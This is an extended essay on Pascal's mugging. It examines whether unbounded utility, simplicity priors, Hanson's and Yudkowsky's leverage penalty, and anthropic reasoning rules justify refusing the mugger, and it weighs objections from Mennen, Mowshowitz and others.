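A failed attempt to refute the theorem shows what it would mean to consider fewer hypotheses. *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* proposes a list of possible worlds in which the i-th has probability 3/4^i and a utility of at most 2^i. The expected utility is then at most 3, even though utility has no upper bound. But the theorem requires the list to include every computable function that fits the data, and many of these have utilities that grow much faster. The counterexample works only if the agent gives those functions zero credence, which breaks Cromwell's rule. Another commenter there thinks people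 oversell the theorem, because it requires a minimum probability for each program before anyone knows whether the program yields a meaningful hypothesis. Solomonoff's prior meets that requirement, so the objection doesn't help anyone who uses that prior.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a wider class of utility functions. It requires utility to be continuous so that a best policy is sure to exist. Continuity means roughly that a long enough stretch of an agent's history settles its utility almost completely. Because there are only finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step, a continuous utility function has to be bounded, so the agent can't keep valuing victims or happy lives in proportion to their number, however large it gets.

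*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) keeps unbounded value and measures divergent expectations with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities that can be multiplied and compared. A chance p of playing a St Petersburg game is worth p times as much as the game itself. This restores many comparisons that ordinary arithmetic can't make, but it doesn't help the listener keep the five dollars, because any positive real probability of an infinite prize, however small, is still worth more than any finite prize.

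### Must credences fall faster than 1/N?

The simplicity prior may assign too much probability to large numbers, and *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* argues that it must. Let f(N) be the prior that giving the stranger money will save exactly N people, and suppose that f never rises as N grows. The numbers from 1 to N then each have a probability of at least f(N). These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so f(N) is at most 1/N, which for a googolplex is one in a googolplex. Hearing the threat can multiply this prior by no more than 1 divided by the probability of hearing it. The post suggests a factor of less than 100 at a gathering of philosophers, and a few billion if only one person in the world had ever thought of the trick. Either factor would still leave the probability of saving a googolplex people negligible.

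The argument is valid, but it depends on the assumption that f never rises. The requirement that probabilities add up to 1 limits how many numbers can have a high probability, but not which ones. As *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains, at most two outcomes can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most four can have 1/4 or more, and so on. By the same reasoning, up to 2^88 numbers can have a probability of one in 2^88, and a googolplex can be one of them.

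According to *Kolmogorov complexity as a hidden factor of scientific discourse* (2013), Solomonoff's prior gives most numbers n a probability slightly below 1/n, but simple ones such as a thousand, a million and a billion stand out as sharp peaks. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a lower bound for every n of a constant times 1/(n log² n). So the objection is correct about a typical number near a googolplex but fails for a googolplex itself, which is one of the highest peaks for an enormous distance in either direction.

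It isn't clear whether a reasonable person's credences should have such peaks. The post's author finds it absurd that adding one victim to a threat could make it more believable, and points out that the number of people who suffer in a universe like ours would look random to anyone who hadn't counted them. A made-up number is much more likely to be round. One reply in the discussion is that a business is more likely to sell for $1,000,000,000 than for $945,234,567. Another is that a mugger who can torture as many people as he likes can torture a round number as easily as he can say it. This seems right to me insofar as the mugger chooses the number, since honest and dishonest people both choose numbers that have names. But it would be a poor reason to expect distant planets to have round numbers of inhabitants.

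Even a prior that never rises doesn't solve the larger problem, because the expected number of victims can still be infinite. Let f(N) be 0.61/N², which adds up to 1 and falls much faster than 1/N. A threat against exactly a googolplex people then adds almost nothing to the expected number of victims. But the total over all values of N is 0.61 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which grows without limit. It does so even if the sum starts at a googolplex, so a mugger could get around this prior by threatening "at least a googolplex" people.

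### Worlds of finite size

*Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* also defends a low prior, but bases it on the size of the mugger's world. If that world is finite, the listener knows almost nothing about its size, and the usual prior for a quantity of unknown scale is proportional to 1/n, which doesn't add up to a finite total. But a world of size n could simulate universes of about n different sizes, so the chance that it would simulate one the size of ours is also about 1/n. Multiplying the two gives 1/n², which does have a finite total and makes the threat less worrying as the number of people threatened grows. Hanson's leverage penalty also makes the prior shrink with that number, but it does so because of the listener's unusual position.

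The post accepts that, for a mugger with unlimited resources, the prior depends only on the complexity of n. It argues that paying would still be a mistake, because the listener should care far more about seizing the mugger's machine to simulate even more people in paradise. A commenter objects that this makes the paradox worse, since chasing ever larger and less likely prizes is harder to accept than losing five dollars.

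The case for 1/n in a finite world rests partly on the idea that a program for a world of size n must be about n bits long. The same commenter points out that Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length and ignores the memory it uses. A short program can print a googolplex digits of pi, even though the digits have no visible pattern. The post's author answers that a googolplex different people would need a googolplex of independent detail. But there may not be that many different people to simulate. If a human brain holds 10^16 bits, it has at most about 10^(3 × 10^15) possible states, so at any given moment nearly all of a googolplex human brains would be in the same state as some other brain. Copies add little to a program's length, because it can produce them with a loop. One participant in the discussion of *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* doesn't count duplicates, which limits the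 stakes, but the limit is still far too high to justify refusing at odds of one in 10^301.

A prior of 1/n² has its own problems. It gives the mugger's world an infinite expected size, by the same sum as before. It also shrinks faster than the stakes grow, and *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* shows how a mugger could exploit this. A listener who refuses to hand over twenty dollars for one large promise might accept two thousand requests for a penny, each with a small promise, although the totals are the same.

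The most awkward reply is that the listener could be wrong about the prior. Suppose the listener is nearly certain that 1/n² is right but allows one chance in a trillion that the simplicity prior is. The claim's overall prior is then at least a trillionth of one in 10^301, and the evidence required for even odds rises by only 40 bits, from 1,000 to about 1,040. The post's author objects that by this reasoning the listener would also owe five dollars to a stranger who said "arglebargle 3^^^^3 banana", since the listener might have misheard a threat. That is a good reason to distrust the calculation that leads from credence to payment, but it doesn't justify ruling out the simplicity prior.

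## If the prior shrinks with the number of victims, belief is out of reach

A simplicity prior depends on how long the mugger's story is and ignores how unusual the story would make the listener. If the story is true, one person in an alley controls the fate of a googolplex others, and hardly anyone can be in that position. The economist Robin Hanson raised this point in 2007, in the discussion of Yudkowsky's original post. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Hanson proposed assuming that whether huge numbers of people get hurt has little to do with what any random person claims they can bring about. Yudkowsky later called the resulting adjustment a leverage penalty, and it is the best argument that no evidence could convince the listener.

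### Counting the people who hold others' fates

*Pascal's Muggle* quantifies Hanson's remark. Suppose a person counts as responsible for someone's fate only if at most ten people's decisions settle it, and a life has at most ten occasions momentous enough to decide how it turns out. Then at most 10 × 10 = 100 people are ever responsible for any one person's fate. A population of N people therefore contains at most 100N pairs of a person and somebody responsible for them.

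A listener who holds the fate of X people accounts for X of those pairs. There is room for at most 100N / X such listeners, so a person chosen at random from the whole population has a chance of at most

100 / X

of being one of them. The two tens are arbitrary. With a single decider and a single occasion the bound would be 1/X, and when X is a googolplex nobody could tell the difference.

The bound doesn't depend on N, so it is the same whether the world contains only the victims or vastly more people. The penalty therefore doesn't require big worlds to be unlikely. An astronomer can believe in a distant galaxy full of inhabitants without any penalty, as long as nothing the astronomer does will affect them. The penalty on large computations that Yudkowsky considered in 2007 would have lowered the prior probability of the galaxy itself.

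One commenter asked about people in the next street, who can hear the mugger but can't affect the outcome. If the penalty applied only to people with power, these neighbours could believe the mugger while the listener couldn't, and any neighbour who stepped forward to help would have to stop believing. The reply was that the penalty should apply to location. In a world with a googolplex victims, almost nobody lives within earshot of the mugger either, so the neighbours and the listener should find the mugger's claim equally probable.

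### Why simplicity still has to count

The leverage penalty alone doesn't justify refusing the mugger. If the probability of affecting X people is exactly 1/X, the expected number of people affected is one, whatever X is, and five dollars is a reasonable price for one life. Yudkowsky imagines a listener who accepts this but haggles, asking whether the mugger would save a five-hundredth as many people for a penny. The probability is then 500 times higher, so the expected number of lives saved is still one, and the listener pays the penny.

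The larger difficulty is the sum over all possible muggers. A chance of 1/X of affecting X people contributes 1, a chance of 1/(X + 1) of affecting X + 1 people contributes another 1, and the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky therefore multiplies the two penalties together. A hypothesis with complexity K, on which the listener holds the fate of X people, gets a prior of at most

2^-K × 100 / X.

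Multiplying by X gives an expected number of at most 100 × 2^-K people. The values of 2^-K for all programs add up to no more than 1, so the total for all such hypotheses is at most 100 people. The sums converge no matter how fast the stakes grow.

Suppose again that the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits to describe. The expected number of victims is then about 10^-299. Even if one person's torture is as bad as losing a trillion dollars, refusing has an expected cost of 10^-287 dollars, so the listener should keep the five dollars. Naming a larger number wouldn't help the mugger, because the penalty would grow in proportion.

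### The sky opens and nothing changes

This prior becomes a problem when the mugger produces evidence. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the listener first turns the mugger down because nobody is likely to be so important. After the robes, the blue fire and the gap in the sky, the mugger offers to explain the physics of the higher universe and to let the listener explore the program containing the people at stake. The listener says that none of it would be enough.

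Until then the mugger had assumed that the penalty was an excuse for not paying a stranger who had shown no proof. The mugger now sees that the listener means it and is behaving like an AI with the penalty programmed into it. The listener agrees: "I'm forbidden a priori to believe I can ever do that much good." The mugger asks why, and points to a green button that will save a googolplex people. The listener answers that even this much evidence can't overcome so small a prior.

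The listener applies Bayes' rule correctly, because evidence can't favour the stranger's claim by anything close to a googolplex to one. Whether the listener should still hand over money in proportion to the strength of the evidence is a separate question. The listener's disbelief is easy to sympathise with, because strangers who claim vast powers and ask for cash are usually frauds, but Yudkowsky's next scene has no stranger in it.

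### The colleague's equations

A few days later, a colleague at the listener's physics institute bursts in with an explanation of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. The equations are short and fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. The listener is excited until a rough calculation shows that, if the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create about a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if humanity destroys itself first. The equations therefore imply that people now alive can affect whether a googolplex people ever exist, and the listener concludes from this that the equations must be wrong.

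The colleague tries to avoid this conclusion by suggesting that everything she does might be so finely balanced that it makes no difference to whether that civilisation comes about. The listener answers that only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so each person's share of the influence over what follows can hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. Dividing a googolplex by ten trillion reduces its exponent, which is a googol, by only 13.

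The penalty applies to the equations and the influence together, not to the equations alone. The listener could therefore accept the equations if they were almost perfectly certain that humanity will never build the computers, or that nobody's present actions affect whether it will. But their chance of being wrong about that would have to be around one in a googolplex, and no historian or engineer could justify such a figure. The listener would then be unreasonably confident about the future of civilisation instead of about physics.

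This objection is much harder to answer than the mugger, because the colleague isn't asking for anything, her theory is simple, and the data would persuade any physicist who hadn't thought about descendants. The rule was meant to protect people from a swindle, but it also determines which theories in cosmology they can accept.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives global warming as a more ordinary example. If humanity lasts for centuries, what we do about warming will affect billions or trillions of future people. A penalty of 1/X would put the prior probability that humanity can do anything about it at one in hundreds of billions or less, which seems far too pessimistic.

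### One of the first hundred billion

A good reply to the worry about global warming is that evidence can overcome a low prior. If the odds against a claim are a trillion to one, about 40 bits of evidence bring them to even. Yudkowsky works through the same reply for the largest stakes that the known universe seems to offer.

The galaxies within humanity's future reach contain about 10^80 atoms, which Yudkowsky very loosely equates with 10^80 centuries of life. About 10^11 humans have lived so far, each for no more than a century or so. If that whole future depends on them, 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries of life are in the crucial position, or one in 10^69. Allowing for ten decisive occasions in each life raises the prior to about 10^-68.

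Overcoming it takes about 226 bits. Ordinary experience supplies far more data than that, and the data bear on whether one is an early human. Very few of those 10^80 life-centuries would contain an ordinary room on Earth, with its furniture and the memories that go with it. If only early humans have such experiences, looking around the room is enough to show that one is an early human.

Believing that you are important even among early humans takes only a little more evidence. If 10^4 people make a major contribution to preventing human extinction, being one of them is another 10^7 times less likely, which adds about 23 bits. Nearly all of the improbability comes from having been born on Earth so early, which people readily accept about themselves.

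The limit of about 66 bits on evidence for the mugger's claim doesn't apply to the figure of 226 bits, because that limit came from human delusions, and a deluded human is still an early human. The only errors that matter here are those of beings elsewhere, or in the distant future, who wrongly experience a life on early Earth. The reply works only if such errors make up fewer than about one in 10^69 life-centuries. Yudkowsky thinks that random hallucinations are rarer than this, but deliberate simulations of the past might not be. If each real early life had 10^20 simulated copies, a person's expected influence would be 10^20 times smaller, though it could still be very large.

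Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every sign of one's own importance as possible self-deception. Someone who did so could never overcome even million-to-one odds against being important, and would have to doubt that they live early in human history.

The reply stops working at a definite point. Even odds require

100 × R / X ≥ 1,

where R is the evidence limit for the claim in question, so the number of people at stake can be at most a hundred times R. The simplicity penalty lowers this ceiling further. With Yudkowsky's most generous limit of 10^(10^26), a person could come to believe that they hold the fate of roughly 10^(10^26) people. That covers the 10^80 life-centuries with an enormous amount to spare. A googolplex is still far beyond it, and so the reply rescues ordinary cosmology but not the colleague's equations.

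### Most people who see this are hallucinating

Yudkowsky gives a reason why the listener shouldn't believe a claim about so many people. Suppose the mugger is telling the truth and a googolplex simulated people exist. A few of them will hallucinate an alley, a stranger and a burning sky. If they are a fraction f of all the simulated people, there are f × 10^(10^100) of them, compared with one listener who is really in the alley.

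The real listener would be in the majority only if f were below one in a googolplex. Even if f were as low as Carroll's estimate for Boltzmann brains, one in 10^(10^66), the number of people hallucinating the scene would be 10^(10^100 − 10^66), which for practical purposes is still a googolplex. So if the mugger's claim is true, almost everyone who has ever seemed to hear it is mistaken about being the listener. The more people the mugger claims to have, the smaller the fraction who are right.

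This argument applies a little less strongly to the colleague's theory. Her googolplex people live in the future, and whether any of them will hallucinate working in a twenty-first-century physics institute depends on what kind of people they are. But over a googolplex lives, an error rate of one in 10^(10^66) would again produce far more imaginary physicists than real ones. The listener could then accept her equations and conclude that he was probably one of the imaginary physicists, living in the future that the equations describe.

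A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* got around the hallucinations by imagining a world in which every simulated person always sees a floating sign saying that they are in a simulation. The listener sees no sign, so none of the googolplex victims could be in the listener's position, and f is zero. Yudkowsky first answered that the missing sign would be extremely strong evidence, which would make an extremely large change in belief reasonable. When the commenter pointed out that this would bring back cosmically large stakes for almost any action, Yudkowsky agreed that it sounded like a problem.

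### Should a theory's population count for or against it?

The floating signs expose an assumption in the leverage penalty about how people should reason from their own existence. Let w be the simplicity prior of a world with a truthful mugger and X victims. One common rule treats a person as a random member of whatever world they are in. A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, also multiplies the probability of each world by the number of people in it, on the grounds that a person is more likely to exist if more people do. The two rules give these relative weights:

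| Possibility | Random member of one's world | Self-indication assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The mugger is truthful and this is the real listener | w / X | w |
| The mugger is truthful and this is a hallucinating victim | w × f | w × f × X |

The second row is f × X times as large as the first under either rule. So as long as some victims hallucinate the scene, a person who seems to be in the alley should think they are much more likely to be a victim than to be the listener. On the self-indication assumption, they should also be practically certain that the googolplex people exist.

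The rules disagree when everyone else sees a sign and f is zero. Under the first rule, the claim keeps its penalty of 1/X, because being the one person without a sign would be a great coincidence. Under the second, the penalty disappears and the claim goes back to the simplicity prior, which brings back the problems that prior caused.

Nick Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher is the standard objection to the second rule. In the story, physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two equally well supported candidates. One implies a universe with a trillion trillion observers, and the other a universe with a trillion times as many. As the physicists prepare an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because on the self-indication assumption the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely to be true.

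Yudkowsky's physicist is equally presumptuous in the opposite direction, rejecting a theory because it implies that too many people would depend on those alive now. Treating oneself as a random member of one's world gives the sensible answer in Bostrom's case, since the physicists wouldn't be unusual under either theory. But it leads to the doomsday argument in the case of the colleague. That argument holds that humanity probably won't have a vast future, because if it did, we would be improbably early. The self-indication assumption cancels the doomsday argument but leads to the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion.

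It seems wrong to settle either question before looking through a telescope. That doesn't refute the penalty, since both rules have defenders and odd consequences. But it means a listener can't rely on the penalty without taking a side in an unresolved dispute. Another commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* says that Hanson accepts the self-indication assumption. If so, his own view doesn't support the penalty when every victim sees a sign.

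### Threats that escape the count

Hanson commented on the 2013 post that the penalty seemed to deal with the basic problem, but he predicted that people would soon find scenarios that undermined it, and several readers did.

One reader proposed a mugger who runs simulations of human civilisation one after another. In each, the mugger offers a few people the chance to keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion gets such an offer, so being one of them isn't especially surprising. Any number of people can make a tiny difference to somebody's life, even though the count limits how many can decide its whole course, and a googolplex tiny differences may still be worth more than five dollars in total.

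A mugger might instead threaten to keep a single person in pain for an enormous number of years. Yudkowsky answers by counting moments instead of people. Every moment of experience happens somewhere in the chain of causes and effects, and nearly all the moments in such a world would belong to the long torture, so a moment in the alley is still very unusual. A commenter on *tactics against antipascal mugging* suggests a threat that this answer doesn't obviously cover, in which one person suffers with an intensity of 3^^^3. If intensity can grow without adding people or moments, there is nothing extra to count. The listener would have to deny that suffering can be so intense or limit how bad it can be.

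The count also fails if there are infinitely many people. We could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, divide them into groups of a googolplex, and give the first person power over the first group, the second person power over the second, and so on forever. Everyone would then have power over a googolplex people, with no one under the power of more than one person. Yudkowsky suspects that the problem here is infinity, not the penalty. But cosmologists have seriously proposed infinite universes, and *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that a theory of rational choice shouldn't depend on whether they are right.

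The mugger in the alley threatens to torture a finite number of ordinary people, so none of these cases shows that the listener should believe that threat. But they do show that a mugger who knew about the penalty could still get the five dollars by making a different threat.

### Choosing a prior for its consequences

Some people would adopt such a penalty without relying on Hanson's count. The defence of dogmatism on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes a prior that falls in proportion to the effect an action might have, and assigns zero probability to infinite effects. The stated reason is that refusing the mugger is obviously reasonable, and this prior allows it without giving up expected value.

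The natural objection is that this is wishful thinking. People should work out what is likely before deciding what to do, but the dogmatist decides first and chooses beliefs to match. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* makes the same objection to Yudkowsky's version. People may have room to adjust their values when those values lead to absurd choices, since values are supposed to express what they want. But probabilities are supposed to track the world, and problems in a calculation about what to do are not evidence about the world.

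The Forum post replies that experience can't justify Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, either. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If every possible sequence of 100 tosses had the same prior, the chance of heads on the next toss would still be one half, because the two remaining sequences are equally likely. To learn anything from the first 99 tosses, a person has to assume beforehand that regular sequences are more probable than irregular ones. Using experience to justify that assumption would be circular. People make it because they couldn't get by otherwise, and the post suggests that they may adopt a dogmatic prior for the same reason.

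A reader objected that many strange assumptions would let people learn equally well. For example, someone could favour simple hypotheses in every case except one, and give a complicated hypothesis they like a much higher prior than its complexity warrants. If usefulness is the only argument for Occam's razor, it hardly distinguishes the razor from these variants. The post's author had no good answer. The comparison between the razor and a dogmatic prior is also weaker because the razor lets evidence change people's minds, while a dogmatic prior prevents this in exactly the cases where evidence would matter most.

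Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to base a similar prior on experience. In his account, people learn from a lifetime of ordinary decisions to expect the value of their actions to follow a bell curve around zero, on which enormous effects are extraordinarily rare. According to the Forum post, experience with everyday choices is probably weak evidence about sorcerers from another dimension.

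A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* argues more generally against any appeal to experience. A human lifetime contains too little evidence to lower a credence from even odds to one in a googolplex, just as it contains too little to do the reverse, so anyone who holds such a low credence must have started with it.

Yudkowsky looked for a state of the world that would make the combined penalty true. Suppose that every computable universe exists, that each one's share of reality halves with every extra bit in its program, and that this share is divided among all the universe's parts. A randomly chosen piece of reality would then control the fates of a googolplex people about as rarely as the penalty implies. This picture mainly shows that the two penalties are consistent with each other, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that reality is like this.

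The penalty also has the same weakness as the 1/n² prior. If the listener sees even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the penalty is wrong and the simplicity prior is right, the expected number of victims is still almost a googolplex. The penalty therefore justifies keeping the five dollars only if the listener is practically certain that the penalty is right.

Yudkowsky argues that human fallibility in general can't be a reason to raise the probability of every wild story, because the probabilities would then add up to more than 1. This doesn't remove the doubt about the penalty, because a simplicity prior given a weight of one trillionth contributes at most a trillionth to the total.

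### Pascal names a falling function

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, test a falling prior by rewriting Bostrom's dialogue from the point where the mugger asks for a single probability that covers any promise. Their Pascal refuses. He compares the request to a contest to name the higher number, in which whoever goes second always wins. He agrees instead to give a formula for the chance that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss:

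1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)).

Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver one promised day at about one in a billion. For larger promises, the chance shrinks almost as fast as the reward grows, so the expected gain never reaches a millionth of a day. Pascal doesn't yet know how many days the mugger will promise, and he guesses that the probability of the mugger promising exactly x days is 1/2^x. Averaged over all possible promises, the offer is worth about two billionths of a day, so he keeps his wallet.

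The mugger then calls in a boss, who has arranged for 2^x other muggers to make the same silent promise whenever the first one promises x days. Each is as likely to deliver as the first. The number of muggers doubles with every extra day and exactly cancels Pascal's 1/2^x, which leaves the sum of

x / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

over every x. The terms climb towards a millionth and never shrink, so the sum has no limit. Pascal protests that the chance of the boss's story being true is one in 1,000 quadrillion. The mugger invites him to divide by that, and the sum still has no limit.

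Pascal then replaces x in the formula with 2^x, which makes the total tiny again. The mugger admits the mathematics works and asks why Pascal didn't use this formula before. Pascal's only reason is that the old one would have made him hand over his wallet, and the boss may have further powers to announce. Pascal sees four options. He can give a probability with a floor above zero, but a large enough promise will outweigh it. He can give one that falls as fast as the rewards rise, but the boss can beat that. He can keep changing the formula to fit each new story, which is ad hoc. Or he can refuse to give any formula, but then he may wonder whether he can give probabilities for anything.

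Hanson's count would give this Pascal the reason he lacks. The penalty depends on the total at stake in a story, however many muggers share in the promise. The boss's story puts roughly x × 2^x days at stake, so a prior that falls with the total should have included the factor of 2^x from the beginning. Pascal's second formula is therefore close to the right one for that story, and he can treat the boss's next announcement in the same way.

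To use this defence, Pascal has to accept Yudkowsky's step from counting people to counting moments, because all the bliss is his own. He also has to treat himself as a random member of his world and accept what that implies for physics. Hiller and Hasan instead have a stranger help Pascal by arguing that rival offers cancel out.

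## After the sky opens: paying without belief, or revising the prior

A listener who accepts the leverage penalty will never believe the mugger, but may pay anyway. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky considers a listener who gives the mugger's story a credence of one in N, where N is the number of lives at stake. When the sky opens, this listener says the mugger is still almost certainly lying, but hands over the five dollars.

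### Paying without believing

That morning, the listener would have put the chance of seeing such a sky below one in a billion. If a truthful mugger would certainly produce it, the likelihood ratio is at least a billion to one, which raises the credence from 1/N to 10^9/N. Multiplying by N gives an expected value of a billion lives for five dollars. N cancels out, so the mugger would gain nothing by naming a larger number.

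This seems less foolish than watching the sky burn and changing nothing. The listener responds in exact proportion to the strength of the evidence and ignores the size of the promise. They also avoid part of the dilemma about evidence, since they can react to the sky without being convinced.

But at a credence of exactly 1/N, the bare threat already has one expected victim, so this listener should have paid before the sky opened. To justify refusing first and paying later, the listener also needs the simplicity penalty, and the decision then depends on the length of the mugger's story. Under the combined penalty, the expected number of victims before any evidence is at most 100 × 2^-K, where K is the story's length in bits. Suppose the listener uses that maximum and considers one person's torture as bad as losing ten million dollars. The listener should then refuse the bare threat if K is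 28 or more. Evidence of a billion to one justifies paying if K is 57 or less, and evidence of 10^20 to one, the generous limit for a human being, justifies paying if K is 94 or less.

So whether the listener pays depends on the length of the story, which nobody knows. If it is between 28 and 57 bits, the listener does what most people would want, refusing a bare threat but handing over five dollars if the sky burns. If it is 1,000 bits, the burning sky raises the expected number of victims only from about 10^-299 to 10^-290, and the listener keeps the money.

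Yudkowsky finds the argument for paying "overly clever" and is nervous about someone who hands over five dollars while claiming a probability of 10^9/N that it will do any good. After the sky opens, this listener changes nothing except to pay, and still treats the mugger's claim as false in every decision that doesn't involve a googolplex people.

### A tip on a horse

Alex Mennen turned this oddity into an objection in 2017. Suppose that after opening the sky, the mugger adds that if the claim about the victims is true, so is some other unlikely statement, which the listener can bet on later. Mennen expects that most people would feel they had been given a useful tip, but a listener who is still practically certain that the claim is false has no reason to feel this.

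Say the tip is for a horse with one chance in 1,000 of winning, and the bookmaker pays 500 to 1. Without the tip, a $1 bet returns about 50 cents on average. A listener who now gives the mugger's claim one chance in 100 should put the horse's chances at about 1.1 percent, which raises the average return to about $5.50. A listener whose credence is 10^9 divided by a googolplex should ignore the tip, and so would pay the mugger $5 but refuse to bet $1 on the horse.

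The test is slightly imperfect, because a being who can open the sky may well know which horse will win a race, whether or not there are a googolplex victims. Someone who bets on that horse may believe only in the mugger's powers, which the leverage penalty allows. Still, the test shows how little the payer's stated credence has to do with how people would actually behave after seeing the sky open.

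Mennen also thinks that Yudkowsky's nervousness reveals the real reason people refuse muggers. If the value of an outcome has no upper limit, any positive probability of a good enough outcome is worth five dollars. Someone who won't pay at some tiny probability, however many lives are at stake, must put an upper limit on the value of saving lives. But Yudkowsky may have been nervous about the disbelief rather than the payment, since the listener also pays the five dollars in the version Yudkowsky prefers.

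### Copies, frauds and a sum that never settles

Mennen also criticizes the leverage penalty itself. Suppose a world contains a googolplex copies of the listener. A real mugger approaches one of them, offers no proof, and kills all the others if that copy refuses to pay. Nobody else meets a mugger or hallucinates one. The copies all reason alike, so they in effect choose a policy together, and one of them is certain to need it. It would be an astonishing coincidence for any particular copy to be the one approached, but the policy's value doesn't depend on that coincidence, so the penalty can't make this world too improbable to matter.

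Readers replied that an equally crowded world containing only ordinary frauds is far more probable. If one copy in ten billion meets a fraud in that world, a policy of paying costs an immense number of people five dollars each. Including this possibility makes refusing seem better.

Mennen's follow-up, *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, answers with a still larger world of N² copies, where N of them meet real muggers who each control the fates of N others. Paying then seems better again, until we consider a world with N² copies and only frauds, and so on. The follow-up compares this to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ... sums to 0 or 1. Mennen had earlier argued that anyone who values lives in strict proportion to their number should pay. The follow-up withdraws this claim because such a person's expected values have no definite total and so don't favor either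 choice.

A much smaller example in the follow-up is more awkward for defenders of the penalty. Suppose there is an even chance that the world contains one person or two, and everyone who exists may bet on which it is. Someone who cares equally about everybody's winnings should bet on the two-person world at odds of up to 2 to 1, because two people win if that world is real. The self-indication assumption gives the same odds, whereas the penalty relies on the rival rule. The mugger's threat is frightening only because the listener counts every victim equally, and anyone who does that has a reason to bet as if the penalty were wrong.

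### Nobody burns the sky for five dollars

Two days after Mennen's criticism, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the listener should refuse at first and pay once the sky opens. He puts the probability that the mugger is honest well above five in a googolplex even before the sky opens, and admits that refusing at that point looks like a contradiction.

Mowshowitz would pay after a miracle, even though a dream, hypnosis or madness still seemed likelier than a truthful mugger, because of what each policy encourages. Paying people who tell a good story gives others a reason to come with stories, just as muggers carry guns because people hand over their wallets at gunpoint. But a policy of paying after miracles attracts no frauds, since anyone who could tear open the sky would have easier ways to get five dollars.

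Yudkowsky objected that real fraud is a small matter next to a googolplex lives. Unless something like the leverage penalty makes the probability low enough, the slight chance that the first request was honest outweighs all the fraud the listener could discourage. Mowshowitz answered that people in the mugger's other worlds reason the same way, so a policy of giving in would do harm on that scale too. This may be right, but nobody has shown that the harm would be large enough. Another reader pointed out that real people hardly ever try this trick, and that a listener worried about fraud could pay the first few muggers and then stop. Mowshowitz's rule matches what most people would do, but it justifies the first refusal only to someone who has already stopped basing the decision on the googolplex lives.

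### Admitting that the prior was wrong

Yudkowsky's preferred listener sees the sky open and starts to doubt the prior. The listener pays the five dollars, offers another twenty for further requests, and promises to listen carefully if the mugger wants to explain why one in N was the wrong prior probability.

The argument for revising the prior is about calibration. Suppose someone gives an event a prior of 10^-100 and then sees evidence of 10^10 to one that it has happened. Bayes' rule moves the credence to 10^-90, which is still practically zero. But misleading evidence that strong should turn up only about once in ten billion occasions, and Yudkowsky remarks that a well-calibrated reasoner shouldn't meet such a case before the age of ten billion days, or about 27 million years. A much more likely explanation is that the evidence is weaker than it looks or that the prior was far too low.

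An ideal reasoner would never need this second look, because it would have worked out everything its assumptions imply before setting its priors. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a theorem, X. A person who accepts the axioms but hasn't found a proof might give X a probability of 50 percent. Someone then shows them a very plausible lemma, Y, that obviously implies X. They now give 90 percent to X and Y both being true. Since X can't be less probable than X and Y together, they raise X to about 91 percent. The person has learned more about what the same axioms imply.

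Yudkowsky similarly says that the open sky shows the listener may have been wrong about how complicated or unnatural the mugger's story is. The listener had to give most stories tiny priors so that the probabilities could add up to 1, and had no time to examine each story. The listener still rejects the mugger's method of imaginary updates, because the sky must actually open to count as evidence. The listener concedes that this is incoherent but says that finite reasoners can't avoid it.

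### Can a person plan to be surprised?

Mennen objects that the theorem supports the opposite conclusion. The person raised the probability of X as soon as they thought of the lemma, without observing anything new. By the same reasoning, the person in the alley should be able to raise the probability of the stranger's claim just by thinking about the sky opening.

Mennen then works out what present credence the thought should lead to. If the listener would give the mugger's claim one chance in 1,000 after seeing the sky open, and the chance of seeing it is about 10^-12, multiplying the two gives a present credence of at least 10^-15. This is because a coherent credence today is the average of the credences a person might justifiably have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. For the same reason, a listener whose credence really is one in a googolplex must put the chance of ever being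 justified in raising it to 10^-15 at no more than 10^15 in a googolplex. Yudkowsky's listener plans to raise it that far if the sky opens.

The need for probabilities to add up to 1 doesn't force anyone to use such tiny numbers either. By the figures in *Pascal's Muggle*, a person could consider far fewer than 10^(10^26) separate hypotheses in a lifetime, so each could have a prior of one in 10^(10^26) without the total exceeding 1. Mennen proposes this prior as a minimum for any claim about the world, a stricter version of Cromwell's rule. Even at that minimum, the threat to a googolplex people would still dominate the calculation.

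One defence is that the listener may be predicting a reaction, not endorsing it. People who see the sky tear open while their neighbours scream might believe anything, and the rule about averages covers only justified changes of mind. But Yudkowsky can't use this defence, because he says revising the prior would be the sensible thing to do.

Planning to be incoherent may cost little. Suppose the listener sells a ticket that pays $1,000 if the sky opens and the mugger's claim is true, and that somebody could settle the bet. The listener gives the claim one chance in a googolplex, so would sell the ticket for almost nothing. If the sky then opened, the listener would give the claim one chance in 1,000 and would buy the ticket back for a dollar. The listener therefore loses a dollar, and only if the sky opens. A coherent listener who counts every victim equally has to pay five dollars now to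 every stranger who claims enough victims.

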